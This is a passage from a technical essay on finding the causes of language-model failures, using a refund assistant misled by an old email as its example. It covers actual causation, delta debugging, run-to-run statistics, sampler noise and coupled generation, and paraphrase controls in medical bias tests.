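where M is the set of equations and u is the context, meaning the background facts that the equations take as given. The equations have to produce a single outcome for each context. For a language model, the sampler's random draws therefore belong in u.

The new element is W, the set of facts held fixed at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so the actual value of "Billy's rock hits" is "no". If we hold that value fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock shatters the bottle whether or not he throws, whichever facts we hold fixed.

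The example of the email that hides a habit has the same structure. We can describe it with four variables: whether the email is present, whether the assistant copies from it, whether the habit supplies the number, and whether the reply says 30 days. In the actual run, the assistant copied from the email and the habit did not supply the number. If we remove the email and keep the habit inactive, the reply no longer says 30 days, so the email is a cause.

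The definition also distinguishes the two columns of the table. Halpern illustrates the contrast with a forest fire, where an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes. If the fire needed both, each is a cause. If either would have been enough, the match and the lightning together form the cause, and each is only part of it. By the same reasoning, the email and the instruction are two causes, while the email and the help page are two parts of one cause. A developer can therefore repair the reply by removing one cause, but removing only one part of a cause leaves the failure in place. Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions of the definition counted each of two sufficient factors as a cause, because they allowed one factor to be imagined absent while testing the other.

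Successes can mislead in a similar way. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the drinker survives. Most people would say the antidote didn't save him. Similarly, if a developer adds "ignore old correspondence" to a prompt that contains no old correspondence, and the reply is correct, the new line is no more the cause of the correct reply than the antidote is of the drinker's survival.

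The developer still has to judge which variables to include. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, stress that a causal claim holds only relative to a particular set of variables and equations, and that two closely related sets can give opposite answers. In the example of the email with a habit behind it, if the only variables are the email and the reply, the reply is "30 days" either way, so the email is not a cause. The email becomes a cause when the developer adds variables for copying and for the habit. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) accepts that this makes judgements about causes partly subjective, but denies that it makes causation itself entirely subjective. In the refund case, the reply of "45 days" is some evidence that copying is a real process and not just a convenient addition to the diagram.

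Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, calls the Halpern and Pearl family of definitions by far the most influential, but refers to dozens of papers that try to improve on it and compares twelve formal definitions. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and judges them by their usefulness. A more basic limitation for debugging is that the Halpern and Pearl definition starts from known equations. A developer doesn't have these equations for a language model, and has to run the model to fill in each row of the table.

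### Why 30 rather than 14, and why 30 rather than a refusal

The choice of reference affects which cause a developer finds. Lipton argues that many "why" questions implicitly ask why one thing happened rather than another, which he calls the foil. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but it doesn't explain why India had one when other countries with a drought did not. The cause of that difference may be that India's government had failed to store enough food.

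On Lipton's account, a good answer names a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. Suppose the shop added a line to its prompt instructing the assistant to answer questions about returns itself, and that the assistant had previously refused these questions and referred customers to the staff. The developer can now ask two questions about the same bad reply.

The assistant said 30 days rather than 14 because of the email. Without the email, the reply changes to 14. The line about returns doesn't explain the difference, since both replies follow it.

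The line about returns explains why the assistant said 30 days rather than refusing. Without the email, the assistant would still have given a deadline, so the email doesn't explain why it answered at all.

Both explanations are correct. A team that uses a refusal as its reference may conclude that the assistant should stop discussing returns, while a team that uses the staff's reply may clean up the attached correspondence. The two teams could argue without noticing that they were answering different questions.

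Lipton gives a practical reason for choosing a working case as the foil. If a car is belching black smoke, many causes of the smoke also make the car run, and removing one of them might stop the engine. Asking why the car smokes rather than runs normally is more likely to lead to a repair. Similarly, deleting every mention of returns would remove the "30 days" but also any useful answer.

A reference case also holds constant everything it shares with the failure, including things nobody has noticed. Lipton considers this an advantage because it makes a vague question definite. It is also why a developer can overlook a hidden instruction that both cases share.

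### The trigger and the training behind it

Even a perfect comparison of two prompts explains only part of the failure. The email triggered it, but another model might have followed the policy when given the same email. Something in this model's training made it respond as it did.

Zeller describes a similar division in ordinary software. A programmer creates a defect in the code. An input then makes the computer run the defective code, which corrupts the program's internal state, and the corruption eventually produces a visible failure. Both the input and the defect cause the failure, though the defect may have been there for years without doing harm.

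In the refund case, the email corresponds to the input. The nearest thing to a defect is whatever the model learned that leads it to prefer an employee's message to a policy document. The analogy is loose because training doesn't leave a faulty line of code to find and rewrite, but the same reasoning applies. Both runs use the same learned numbers, so training is constant, like the earth under Mill's pendulum. Testing more prompts can show the tendency in more detail, for instance that the assistant trusts emails but not help pages, but it can't show which training material produced the tendency.

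To show that particular training material caused a failure, a developer would need two models trained in the same way except for that material. Most developers can't arrange this, and comparing two companies' models is a poor substitute because they differ in many other ways.

The distinction affects the repair because deleting the email corrects this reply, but the same tendency may cause a similar failure next week with a forwarded message or a scanned leaflet. Zeller warns that the change that proves a cause fixes the failure in question but may leave related failures in place. He also says that a cause need not be an error. A computer can catch a virus from an email, even though emails may legitimately contain anything. Similarly, the employee who once promised 30 days may have been right at the time. Whether the mistake lies in the model or in the software that attached the email depends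 on what each was supposed to do, which experiments on the prompt can't show.

### Delta debugging

Lipton admits that real cases seldom differ in only one way that matters, and a failing prompt may differ from a working one in dozens of lines. Delta debugging helps in such cases. Zeller's *Yesterday, My Program Worked. Today, It Does Not. Why?* (1999) describes its use on a new version of the debugger GDB that no longer worked with another program. Delta debugging found the one responsible change among 178,000 changed lines within a few hours.

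The version in Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* starts with a working case, a failing case and a list of the changes that turn the first into the second. It also needs an automatic test that returns "pass", "fail" or "unresolved". The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Split the changes into two groups of similar size, and test each group alone.
2. If a group fails, discard the rest and return to step 1 with that group.
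3. If no group fails, test what remains after removing each group in turn. If one of these larger sets fails, keep it and continue with groups of the same size.
4. If nothing has failed, use twice as many groups, each about half as large, and try again.
5. Stop when every group is a single change and removing any one of them makes the failure disappear.

Suppose the old email has eight lines, and the working prompt is the same prompt without the email. Line 7 reads "You have 30 days to send them back." The other lines are harmless, and the assistant always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

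| Test | Email lines in the prompt | Reply | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 14 days | Test the other half |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 30 days | Keep these four lines and split them |
| 3 | 5, 6 | 14 days | Test the other half |
| 4 | 7, 8 | 30 days | Keep these two lines and split them |
| 5 | 7 | 30 days | Stop, because one line is left |

Zeller illustrates the algorithm with the same sequence of five tests. When a single change is responsible and every set containing it fails, the algorithm needs at most 2 log₂ *n* tests for *n* changes, which is 6 for eight lines. In the worst case it needs *n*² + 3*n* tests, which is 88 for eight lines. The search takes longer when the failure occurs only with several changes together. In another of Zeller's examples with eight changes, the failure needs changes 1, 7 and 8, and the algorithm finds them after 19 different tests.

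Delta debugging also works on larger inputs. The Mozilla web browser crashed when a user printed a certain page. In 139 automatic test runs, delta debugging reduced 95 user actions to 3 and 896 lines of the page to 1. Reducing that line further showed that a single tag, `<SELECT>`, was enough to cause the crash.

A second version of the algorithm saves time by narrowing the gap between a failing case and a working one. When a test fails, it shrinks the failing case, and when a test passes, it enlarges the working case. On the Mozilla line, this took 7 tests instead of 26 and produced two nearly identical inputs, one of which lacked the "<" that made `SELECT` into a tag. Applied to a prompt, the algorithm would produce a pair in the sense used here, two prompts that are identical except for one small difference.

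The Mozilla page contained several `<SELECT>` tags, and the algorithm reported only one. It would likewise keep only the email or the help page, whichever it found first, because either is enough to cause the failure. A developer who then deleted the reported document from the original prompt would still get "30 days". Zeller suggests fixing the first problem, repeating the test, and running the algorithm again if the failure persists.

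### Where the algorithm's assumptions fail for a language model

Medical researchers establish causes by comparing rates among patients who respond differently, so Zeller is too strict in requiring repeatable experiments and stating that causality cannot be proved without determinism. But the algorithm as written does depend on getting the same result each time. Suppose line 7 makes the assistant say 30 days in only 60% of runs. Tests 2, 4 and 5 all contain the line, and the chance that all three fail is 0.6³, or about 22%. If test 2 passes, the algorithm starts splitting the email into quarters, as though the failure needed lines from both halves. An accidental failure in test 1 would be worse, because the algorithm would discard line 7 and never return to it.

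The developer can replace each test with a batch of runs and count the batch as a failure if its failure rate reaches a chosen cut-off. With 50 runs per batch, the short search above needs 250 runs and the worst case needs 4,400. But suppose four lines each add 10 percentage points to the failure rate, starting from zero, and the cut-off is 30%. Any three of them reach it, so the algorithm reports three lines and leaves out a fourth that contributes just as much.

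Another assumption is that the changes can be separated. Line 7 is "send them back", and the boots may be mentioned only in line 6, so line 7 loses some of its meaning on its own. Programs have the same problem, but a compiler rejects a program with broken grammar, and Zeller could mark those tests as unresolved. A language model usually answers even a broken prompt, and the developer may record the answer as an ordinary pass. *Hierarchical Delta Debugging* reduces the number of inconclusive tests on programs by producing only grammatically valid inputs. Cutting a prompt by whole paragraphs follows the same idea, although one paragraph can still depend on another. Short fragments may also violate the third premise, since no customer's prompt would contain just one line of an old email.

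Later text can also cancel earlier text. Zeller gives the example of a program that fails whenever an opening tag lacks its closing tag. In the input `<A></A><B>`, the fault is in `<B>`, but the algorithm may split the input after `<A>`, get a failure and report `<A>`. An email could easily cause the same mistake. Suppose line 4 promises 30 days, line 5 corrects this to 14, and line 7 promises 30 days again. The first test includes only lines 1 to 4, so it fails because the correction is missing, and the search ends at line 4. But in the full email, line 5 cancels line 4, and line 7 misled the assistant.

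Finally, a shortened input can produce the same symptom for a different reason. When Zeller fed random characters to Unix programs, some of the reduced inputs crashed them at a different place from the original. He repeated the experiments, counting only crashes that occurred at the same point in the program and were reached through the same functions. A reply of "30 days" doesn't show how the model produced it, so the figure might come from the email or from the model's tendency to give a figure common in retail. Before starting the search, the developer can change the email's figure to one shops are unlikely to offer, such as 37 days, and count only the replies that repeat it.

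## Differences that arise by chance

Suppose the refund assistant gives the wrong deadline in 40% of runs, and deleting the old email doesn't change that rate. The developer runs the prompt once with the email and once without it. One reply is right and the other wrong with probability

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48

so almost half of such pairs show a difference that has nothing to do with the email.

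Chance misleads developers even more often when they start from a failed run, as they do in most debugging. A useless edit then seems to fix the failure 60% of the time. If a developer tries five useless edits, running each once, the chance that at least one seems to work is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%.

The same thing happens with test sets. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing each of 1,000 prompts, and it fails about 100 on the first run. The developer adds a sentence to the instructions that has no effect on the failure rate, then reruns only those 100 prompts. About 90 now pass. If the developer had rerun all 1,000, the model would have failed about 100 again, most of them prompts it had passed the first time.

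### How many runs a comparison needs

To guard against chance differences, the developer can run both versions of the prompt many times and compare their failure rates. The developer should leave out the failure that started the investigation, because counting it would inflate the estimated rate. If the true rate is 40%, counting that failure with four new runs would give an estimate of 52% on average.

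If the two versions fail at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the developer runs each *n* times, the standard error of the difference between the observed rates is

√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

The standard error is roughly how far the observed difference tends to fall from the true one. If both rates are 40% and each side has 30 runs, it is √(0.24/30 + 0.24/30), or about 0.13. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, or plus or minus 25 percentage points here.

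| Runs of each version | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | ± 43 points |
| 30 | 0.13 | ± 25 points |
| 100 | 0.07 | ± 14 points |
| 400 | 0.03 | ± 7 points |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | ± 4 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs. Suppose 12 of 30 runs fail with the email and 6 of 30 fail without it. The failure rate is 20 points lower without the email, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3 points higher to 43 points lower, so the email may make no difference. Even if deleting the email does cut the rate from 40% to 20%, an experiment of this size will fail to detect the effect more than half the time.

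Large effects take fewer runs to detect. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 runs failed with the email and 1 of 100 without it, a gap of more than four standard errors.

The formula doesn't work when a version never fails, because it then gives that version an error of zero. Thirty clean runs don't show that a failure is gone, since a prompt that fails 9.5% of the time will still produce 30 clean runs in a row about once in 20 attempts.

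### Testing a change on many prompts

A change to the assistant's standing instructions affects every customer, so the developer will want to test it on many questions. Suppose the assistant answers each of 200 questions once under the old instructions and once under the new ones.

| | New instructions: right | New instructions: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions: right | 130 | 8 |
| Old instructions: wrong | 24 | 38 |

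McNemar's test uses only the 32 questions on which the outcome changed. If the new instructions made no difference, each of these would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, like the toss of a coin. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 comes up in about 0.7% of sets of 32 tosses, so chance is a poor explanation. With *b* changes in one direction and *c* in the other, a common approximation is

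(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

which is 256/32 = 8 here. When nothing but chance is at work, the value exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

If the developer ignored the pairing and treated the two totals, 69% right and 77% right, as results from unrelated groups of questions, the difference would be 8 points plus or minus 9, which is inconclusive. With the pairing, it is 8 points plus or minus 5. The paired comparison is more precise because the model tends to get easy questions right both times and hard ones wrong both times, so differences in difficulty cancel out.

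The developer has to choose the questions without regard to how the old instructions did on them. If the developer includes only earlier failures and reuses their old results, the top row of the table is empty and every change counts as a repair. The test also assumes that the questions are independent, so ten rewordings of one question provide less evidence than ten different questions. The test doesn't show which of the 24 repairs happened by chance. If the 8 new failures all happened by chance, probably about 8 of the repairs did too.

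### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Thinking Machines got 80 different texts at temperature 0 because rounding depends on the order in which numbers are added. In the company's example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a request can get slightly different scores in different batches, even when the calculation is perfectly repeatable for each batch. The developer usually can't choose which other users' requests share the batch. A common explanation for these differences, that parallel processors finish their additions in an unpredictable order, is therefore incomplete.

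*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small test of this with one prompt and Qwen3-8B at temperature 0. In a batch of 8 copies of the prompt, the output first differed from a solo run at token 58. The output matched the solo run exactly in batches of 32 and 128 copies, and in a batch of 128 mixed prompts. A single prompt is too little to estimate how often outputs change, but the result shows that a few matching reruns don't prove a system is repeatable.

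Repeated calls to an idle server can also give matching outputs even when the outputs would vary under load. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) reports tests of medical agents run on the researchers' own hardware. When they sent 20 identical calls in sequence at temperature 0, all 20 outputs matched. With other requests running at the same time, 4 of 12 test conditions produced more than one text.

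Most of these changes affect only the wording, but some affect the answer. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) describes a rerun of four models at temperature 0 on 6,596 rewordings of 902 school mathematics questions. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed, about equally in both directions, which is the pattern assumed in McNemar's test when there is no underlying difference between the runs.

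An overall score can hide such changes. In *MemCode* (2026), a study of memory systems for agents, GPT-4o mini answered the same 1,540 questions six times at temperature 0. The best and worst runs differed by 13 correct answers. The first two runs differed by only one, but accuracy rose by about a percentage point on one type of question and fell by about a percentage point on another. Some of this variation may come from the program that graded the answers.

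*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that rounding matters only when the top two scores are close. The remaining variation therefore occurs mainly on questions where the model is nearly undecided. An irrelevant edit can also change the answers to those questions, so a repeatable change at temperature 0 may still mean very little. *M-GATE* (2026), a language test, adds that models that reason at length are the most vulnerable to this variation, because an early change has more text in which to grow.

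Some services don't allow temperature 0. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a hosted model whose temperature the researchers couldn't set gave a different score on about two thirds of repeated identical calls. They estimated that it behaved like a model sampled at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.9. They advise measuring this noise directly. To do this, the developer can run the unedited prompt 60 times, split the results into two groups of 30, and compare the groups as if one came from the edited prompt.

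Developers who run their own models can remove the variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode, built on Thinking Machines' routines, in which the batch no longer affects the result. In tests of 50 trials each on Qwen3-8B, the ordinary mode produced between 1 and 18 different outputs, while the new mode always produced one. The new mode was about 34% slower on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' original version. LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

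Many programs let the user make a run repeatable by setting a seed, a number that determines all the random draws. Five runs with the same seed therefore count as only one sample.

### Reusing the same random draws

A developer who controls the sampler can make the two sides of a comparison share their luck. This is called coupled generation, and it usually relies on the Gumbel-max method, which picks each token in three steps:

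1. For every token, draw a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and turn it into a noise value, *g* = −ln(−ln *u*).
2. Add the noise value to the natural logarithm of the token's probability.
3. Write the token with the largest total.

Suppose the model has only three possible next tokens after "You can return it within". "14" has a probability of 0.50, "30" has 0.40, and "two", as in "two weeks", has 0.10. The failure rate is 40%. Deleting the email changes the probabilities to 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10.

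| Token | Noise | Log probability with email | Total with email | Log probability without email | Total without email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | −0.20 | −0.69 | −0.89 | −0.22 | **−0.42** |
| 30 | 0.70 | −0.92 | **−0.22** | −2.30 | −1.60 |
| two | 0.40 | −2.30 | −1.90 | −2.30 | −1.90 |

The noise is enough to put "30" ahead of "14" when the email is present, but the same noise is not enough when the email is removed, so the assistant then writes "14".

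Suppose the developer deletes only the employee's signature, and the probabilities change only slightly, to 0.52, 0.38 and 0.10. With the same noise, "30" still has the largest total, so the reply stays wrong. With new noise, the reply would have been right 62% of the time, and the developer might have concluded that the signature caused the error.

The method still produces each token with the probability the model assigns it. The quantity −ln *u* behaves like the waiting time until a random event. Dividing it by the token's probability tends to give likely tokens shorter waits, and the token with the largest total is the one with the shortest wait. The chance that a token has the shortest wait is exactly its assigned probability. Reusing the noise therefore changes which replies the developer compares, but not how often each version of the prompt fails.

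*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) emphasises a property called counterfactual stability, which means that another token can replace the original only if the edit has made that token more likely relative to the original. If token A is chosen when its probability is 60% and B's is 40%, it is also chosen with the same noise when the probabilities are 70% and 30%.

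Setting the same seed isn't always enough to reuse the noise. When the model continues from a partly written reply, it makes fewer draws than it did for the full reply, so the draws no longer match the same token positions. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every token and restore it at the matching position.

### How shared noise reduces the number of runs

The benefit of shared noise is easiest to see when there are only two possible replies, each a single token. Suppose an edit raises the chance of the right reply from 60% to 90%. With separate noise, the edit appears to repair a wrong reply in 36% of pairs and break a correct one in 6%. With shared noise, it repairs 30% and breaks none. Both methods give the correct average improvement of 30 percentage points, but the estimate varies less with shared noise.

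The general formula comes from Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, who study comparisons between models. If *X* and *Y* are the scores of the two sides, then

Var(separate) = Var(shared) + 2 Cov(*X*, *Y*)

where each variance is that of the difference *X* − *Y*, and the covariance is the one under shared noise. In the two-reply example, the variance is 0.33 with separate noise and 0.21 with shared noise, so the developer needs about 36% fewer pairs for the same precision. If the two sides don't tend to succeed and fail together, the covariance is zero and nothing is gained.

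Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this on two small Llama models, with one and three billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions in college computer science. With shared noise, they needed 40% fewer samples to estimate the difference in accuracy to within about 3.4 points. The reduction reached 75% for pairs of more similar models, but there was essentially none for very different models. The method requires both models to use the same set of tokens, which rules out many comparisons between different companies' models.

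Shared noise can also change which models rank first. The researchers had six Llama models answer 500 questions from a public chat site, with ten seeds each, and asked GPT-4o to choose the better reply in each pair or declare a tie. With separate noise, the original 8-billion-parameter model and a copy compressed to 8 bits shared first place because their win rates, 38.6% and 38.3%, were too close to rank one above the other. With shared noise, ties between the two models rose by 24%, their win rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original ranked first alone.

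Ties matter because a win rate counts only wins. In the two-reply case, Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that wins minus losses are the same on average with shared or separate noise, because separate noise adds the same number of accidental wins to both sides. But those extra wins aren't spread evenly among three or more models, and their paper gives an invented example in which the model ranked last with separate noise comes first with shared noise. A developer can avoid that change in ranking by comparing wins minus losses.

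### What an edit does and what it would have done

A developer can ask how often the assistant fails when the email is absent, and whether this particular failed reply would have been right without it.

The first question is about an intervention, and the developer can answer it by deleting the email and running the prompt many times. The second is about a counterfactual in Judea Pearl's strict sense, where everything about the original run, including the random draws, stays the same except the email. A counterfactual prompt isn't enough by itself to answer the second question, because running it with new draws is only an intervention.

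Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* that two systems can agree on the result of every intervention and disagree about counterfactuals. Suppose the assistant writes the wrong answer, "30", with probability 0.51 and the right answer, "14", with probability 0.49, and a trivial edit swaps the two probabilities. The edit barely changes the failure rate. Under the Gumbel-max method, 96% of the failing replies would still have been wrong after the edit.

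Another sampler could list the tokens from most to least likely, lay their probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, and pick a random point. "30" covers the line from 0 to 0.51 before the edit, and "14" covers the same stretch after it. Any random point that produced a failing reply before the edit would therefore produce a correct one after it. Both samplers produce "30" in 51% of runs before the edit and 49% after it, so no one could tell them apart from ordinary reruns, however many there were.

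A developer who wrote the sampler or can read its code can check how it uses random noise to choose tokens. For a hosted model, the developer has to assume a noise model. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) describes the Gumbel-max model as "a modeling choice rather than a discovered structure". Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge criticism of counterfactual stability, including that it sometimes permits the kind of counterfactual it was meant to exclude.

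Whichever sampler the system uses, the failure rates still put bounds on the share of failures that the edit would have avoided. In the example with rates of 51% and 49%, that share could be anywhere from 4% to 100%, so the developer can learn almost nothing from the rates about a particular reply. For most repairs the developer needs only the rates, because next week's customers will get new random draws.

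If nobody saved the noise, a developer can reconstruct possible values from the reply. For each step, Ravfogel and colleagues randomly draw noise values that would have led the model to choose the observed token, then use them in the edited run. Many sets of values fit the same reply, so the developer should repeat the draw and treat the results as a range of possible counterfactuals.

The reconstruction is less meaningful for text the model would rarely write, such as a reply from the shop's staff. McNichols and colleagues recovered noise from students' writing and reused it to generate improved versions that stayed close to the originals. They found that the noise was a much better guide after they trained the model on student writing.

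### After the two texts diverge

Shared noise is most informative up to the point where the two outputs diverge. Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B for a story about a captain, and it wrote about Captain Lyra, who searches for a legendary island. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model rewrite the rest. The new story departed from the original after a few tokens when the model used new noise, but only after more than a sentence when it reused the original noise. Lyra loses everything for gold, while Maeve wishes for her lost love and he returns.

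In a larger test, the researchers made two separate one-token changes to each of 2,000 replies and compared the text that followed each change with the original. Reusing the original noise made the texts more alike on average than using new noise did, but not identical.

Once the texts differ, each later token follows a different prefix, so its probabilities differ too. The two runs also start to use the same random numbers for different decisions. If one reply says "it" and the other says "your boots", the random numbers that helped to choose "30" in the first reply may help to choose "within" in the second.

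Later differences are therefore hard to interpret individually. Ravfogel and colleagues altered the internal numbers of an older model, GPT-2 XL, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They then regenerated sentences about the museum using the same random noise as the originals. In one, the founding date changed from 1308 to 1108 and the founder from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian. We can't tell from this pair whether the alteration directly affected what the model had learned about the founder, or whether the word "Rome" led it to name a pope.

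The refund assistant's developer can use shared noise to see whether deleting the email changes the deadline. Repeating the comparison with many seeds then shows how often the customer gets the right advice with and without the email. The analysis should keep runs with the same seed paired, as in McNemar's test. Shared noise can't show whether the email's "30", its tone or its length caused a change, and any outside tools the assistant uses may have their own randomness.

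## What an edit to the prompt changes besides its target

Even when repeated runs show that deleting the old email helps, the developer doesn't know which part of the email mattered, because the deletion removed its tone and length along with the figure "30". Every counterfactual prompt has this problem to some degree, because a developer can change a fact only by changing words, and the new words differ from the old ones in other ways too. Researchers have examined the problem most closely in medical texts, where they change a patient's gender or race and see whether the model's advice changes.

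### Why a gender swap is a compound edit

Changing "a 45-year-old man" to "a 45-year-old woman" requires changing the pronouns too, and English pronouns don't correspond one to one. "Her" becomes "him" in "the nurse gave her a tablet" but "his" in "her tablet". *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a program that chooses between them by looking at the neighbouring words. The program doesn't change names, so the edited text may refer to a patient called Mary as "he". It also swaps gendered words that refer to other people, so the patient's mother may become the patient's father.

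Fixed templates can introduce more visible errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) began medical exam questions with a phrase giving the patient's race and sex, and used an age of 45 when their program didn't find one in the question. One edited question began "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman". The model's answer changed, but the garbled sentence could explain the change just as well as the race or sex could. The researchers call the procedure a stress test, not a clean causal intervention.

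Even swapping one word can change how natural the text sounds. People often write "Black president" but seldom "White president", since they tend to mention race only when they see it as unusual. Kohankhaki et al. (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, suggest that this habit may produce some of the differences measured in bias tests.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call every such edit a compound treatment, a term from medical statistics. For example, the effect of losing ten kilograms on a patient's blood pressure may depend on whether the patient loses the weight through exercise, surgery or illness. Similarly, "the effect of gender on the diagnosis" has no single value if the model reacts differently to a changed pronoun, a changed first name and a line reading "gender: female". *Different Demographic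 Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels as ways of indicating that a person belongs to the same group, and finds that they can lead to different conclusions about bias.

*VoirDire* (2026) separates the effect of a rewrite into the intended change, accidental changes to the content being evaluated, and other unintended changes. In a gender swap, an editor who also turns "severe pain" into "bad pain" has accidentally changed a medical fact. A difference in the number of tokens is also unintended but has no medical meaning.

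A developer can define the edit more narrowly, for example by asking only about the word "woman" in the first line, or try many wordings and check that the effect is stable. Yang and colleagues instead compare the edit with one that changes the wording but not the meaning.

### A paraphrase as the control

Yang and colleagues took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and left out those where the patient's gender was clinically relevant. They swapped all the gendered terms and measured the flip rate, the share of questions on which the model's final answer changed. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions. Taken alone, this result looks like strong evidence that gender affects the model's diagnoses.

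The researchers then paraphrased one randomly chosen sentence in each original question, leaving the gender unchanged. The same model changed its answer on 14.1% of the questions, or about 130, compared with 137 for the gender swap. Chance could easily explain the difference (*p* = 0.27). The 14.1% is a paraphrase baseline, the amount of change that rewording produces by itself.

A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, changed 7.4% of its answers after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase. Chance explains this gap less well (*p* = 0.038), so the gender swap may have had some effect of its own on this model. But it changed only 1.4 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did, much less than the 7.4% effect that would have been inferred without the paraphrase baseline.

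### Matching the size of the edit

A paraphrase baseline is fair only if the paraphrase changes about as much text as the edit being tested. To check this, Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B descriptions of 100 patients and asked whether each could manage at home. Rewording about 5% of the tokens in each description changed 6% of the answers, and rewording 60% changed 14%. Comparing a gender swap that alters 3% of the tokens with a paraphrase that alters 20% would therefore make the swap look harmless, even if the model did react to gender.

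To match a paraphrase to an edit, the researchers count the insertions, deletions and replacements in the edit and divide by the number of tokens in the original text. They then ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase with the same share of changes, to within half a percentage point, and give it up to 50 attempts. One message in the data comes from a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes 1 of the 58 tokens. The matched paraphrase also changes one, replacing "a somewhat intense ache" with "a fairly intense ache".

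### Measuring a change that flips no answer

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 before an edit and 0.85 after it. "Yes" is still much more likely than "no", so the answer at temperature 0 doesn't change and the edit adds nothing to the flip rate. But at temperature 1, the chance of a "no" triples from 5% to 15%, so if "no" is wrong, three times as many users will get the wrong answer.

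The Jensen-Shannon divergence registers such shifts because it compares the probabilities themselves. If *P* and *Q* are the model's probabilities before and after the edit, and *M* is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(k) log₂(P(k)/M(k)) + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂(Q(k)/M(k))

where the sums run over the possible answers *k*. The result is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. Here *P* is (0.95, 0.05), *Q* is (0.85, 0.15) and *M* is (0.90, 0.10), which gives a divergence of about 0.02. Yang and colleagues also use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares *P* with *Q* directly and has no upper limit.

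The Jensen-Shannon divergence has no direction. It would be the same 0.02 if the probability had risen from 0.85 to 0.95. A developer who suspects bias against women needs to know which way the answers move, and for that Yang and colleagues use a signed regression:

Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ

For each text *i*, Δᵢ is the output after the gender swap minus the output after the matched paraphrase. The sign *d*ᵢ is +1 if the swap makes the person female and −1 if male, and εᵢ is the part the rest of the equation doesn't explain. The outputs are log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so the fall from 0.95 to 0.85 is a change of about −1.2.

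Suppose one edit makes a person female and the log-odds of "professor" fall by 0.6, while another edit makes a person male and the log-odds rise by 0.4. The plain average is −0.1. Multiplying each change by +1 if the edit made the person female and −1 if it made the person male gives −0.6 and −0.4, which average to −0.5, the estimate of β. Changes with no consistent direction tend to cancel in this average as the number of texts grows.

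Both measures need a short list of possible answers and the model's probabilities for them, or estimates from repeated runs.

### The MedPerturb dispute

Yang and colleagues applied the baseline to a claim in *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) that changes of gender and style affect language models' treatment advice more than clinicians'. The advice covered whether a patient could manage at home, should come in for a visit, and needed a test or some other resource. Llama 3 8B made the edits, which swapped the patient's gender, removed it, or added uncertain ("maybe", "sort of") or colourful ("wow", "really") language.

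The reanalysis covered 100 cases and two models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. It compared four edits with matched paraphrases on three questions and five measures for each model, making 120 tests. Only 5 were significant after correcting for the number of tests. All 5 were for colourful language on the 8B model, and none were for gender. When the question was whether the patient could manage at home, the share of the 8B model's answers that changed was 17 percentage points higher with colourful language than with the paraphrases.

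The result for colourful language needs some caution because some of the control paraphrases changed fewer tokens than the edit did, which makes the edit look more powerful. Half of the paraphrases for this edit reached at least 97% of their target number of token changes, but a few fell far short. In the case of the aching arms, adding colourful language took 222 token changes, nearly four times the length of the message, while the best paraphrase after 50 attempts made only 142.

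An edit can seem to have a larger effect when the control changes the prompt much less. The researchers also compared each edit with adding one fixed sentence, "A family member came with me to the appointment." Colourful language seemed to change the 70B model's answers about managing at home 10 percentage points more often than this sentence did, but only 2 points more often than the matched paraphrases did. The effects of gender edits were not significant against either control.

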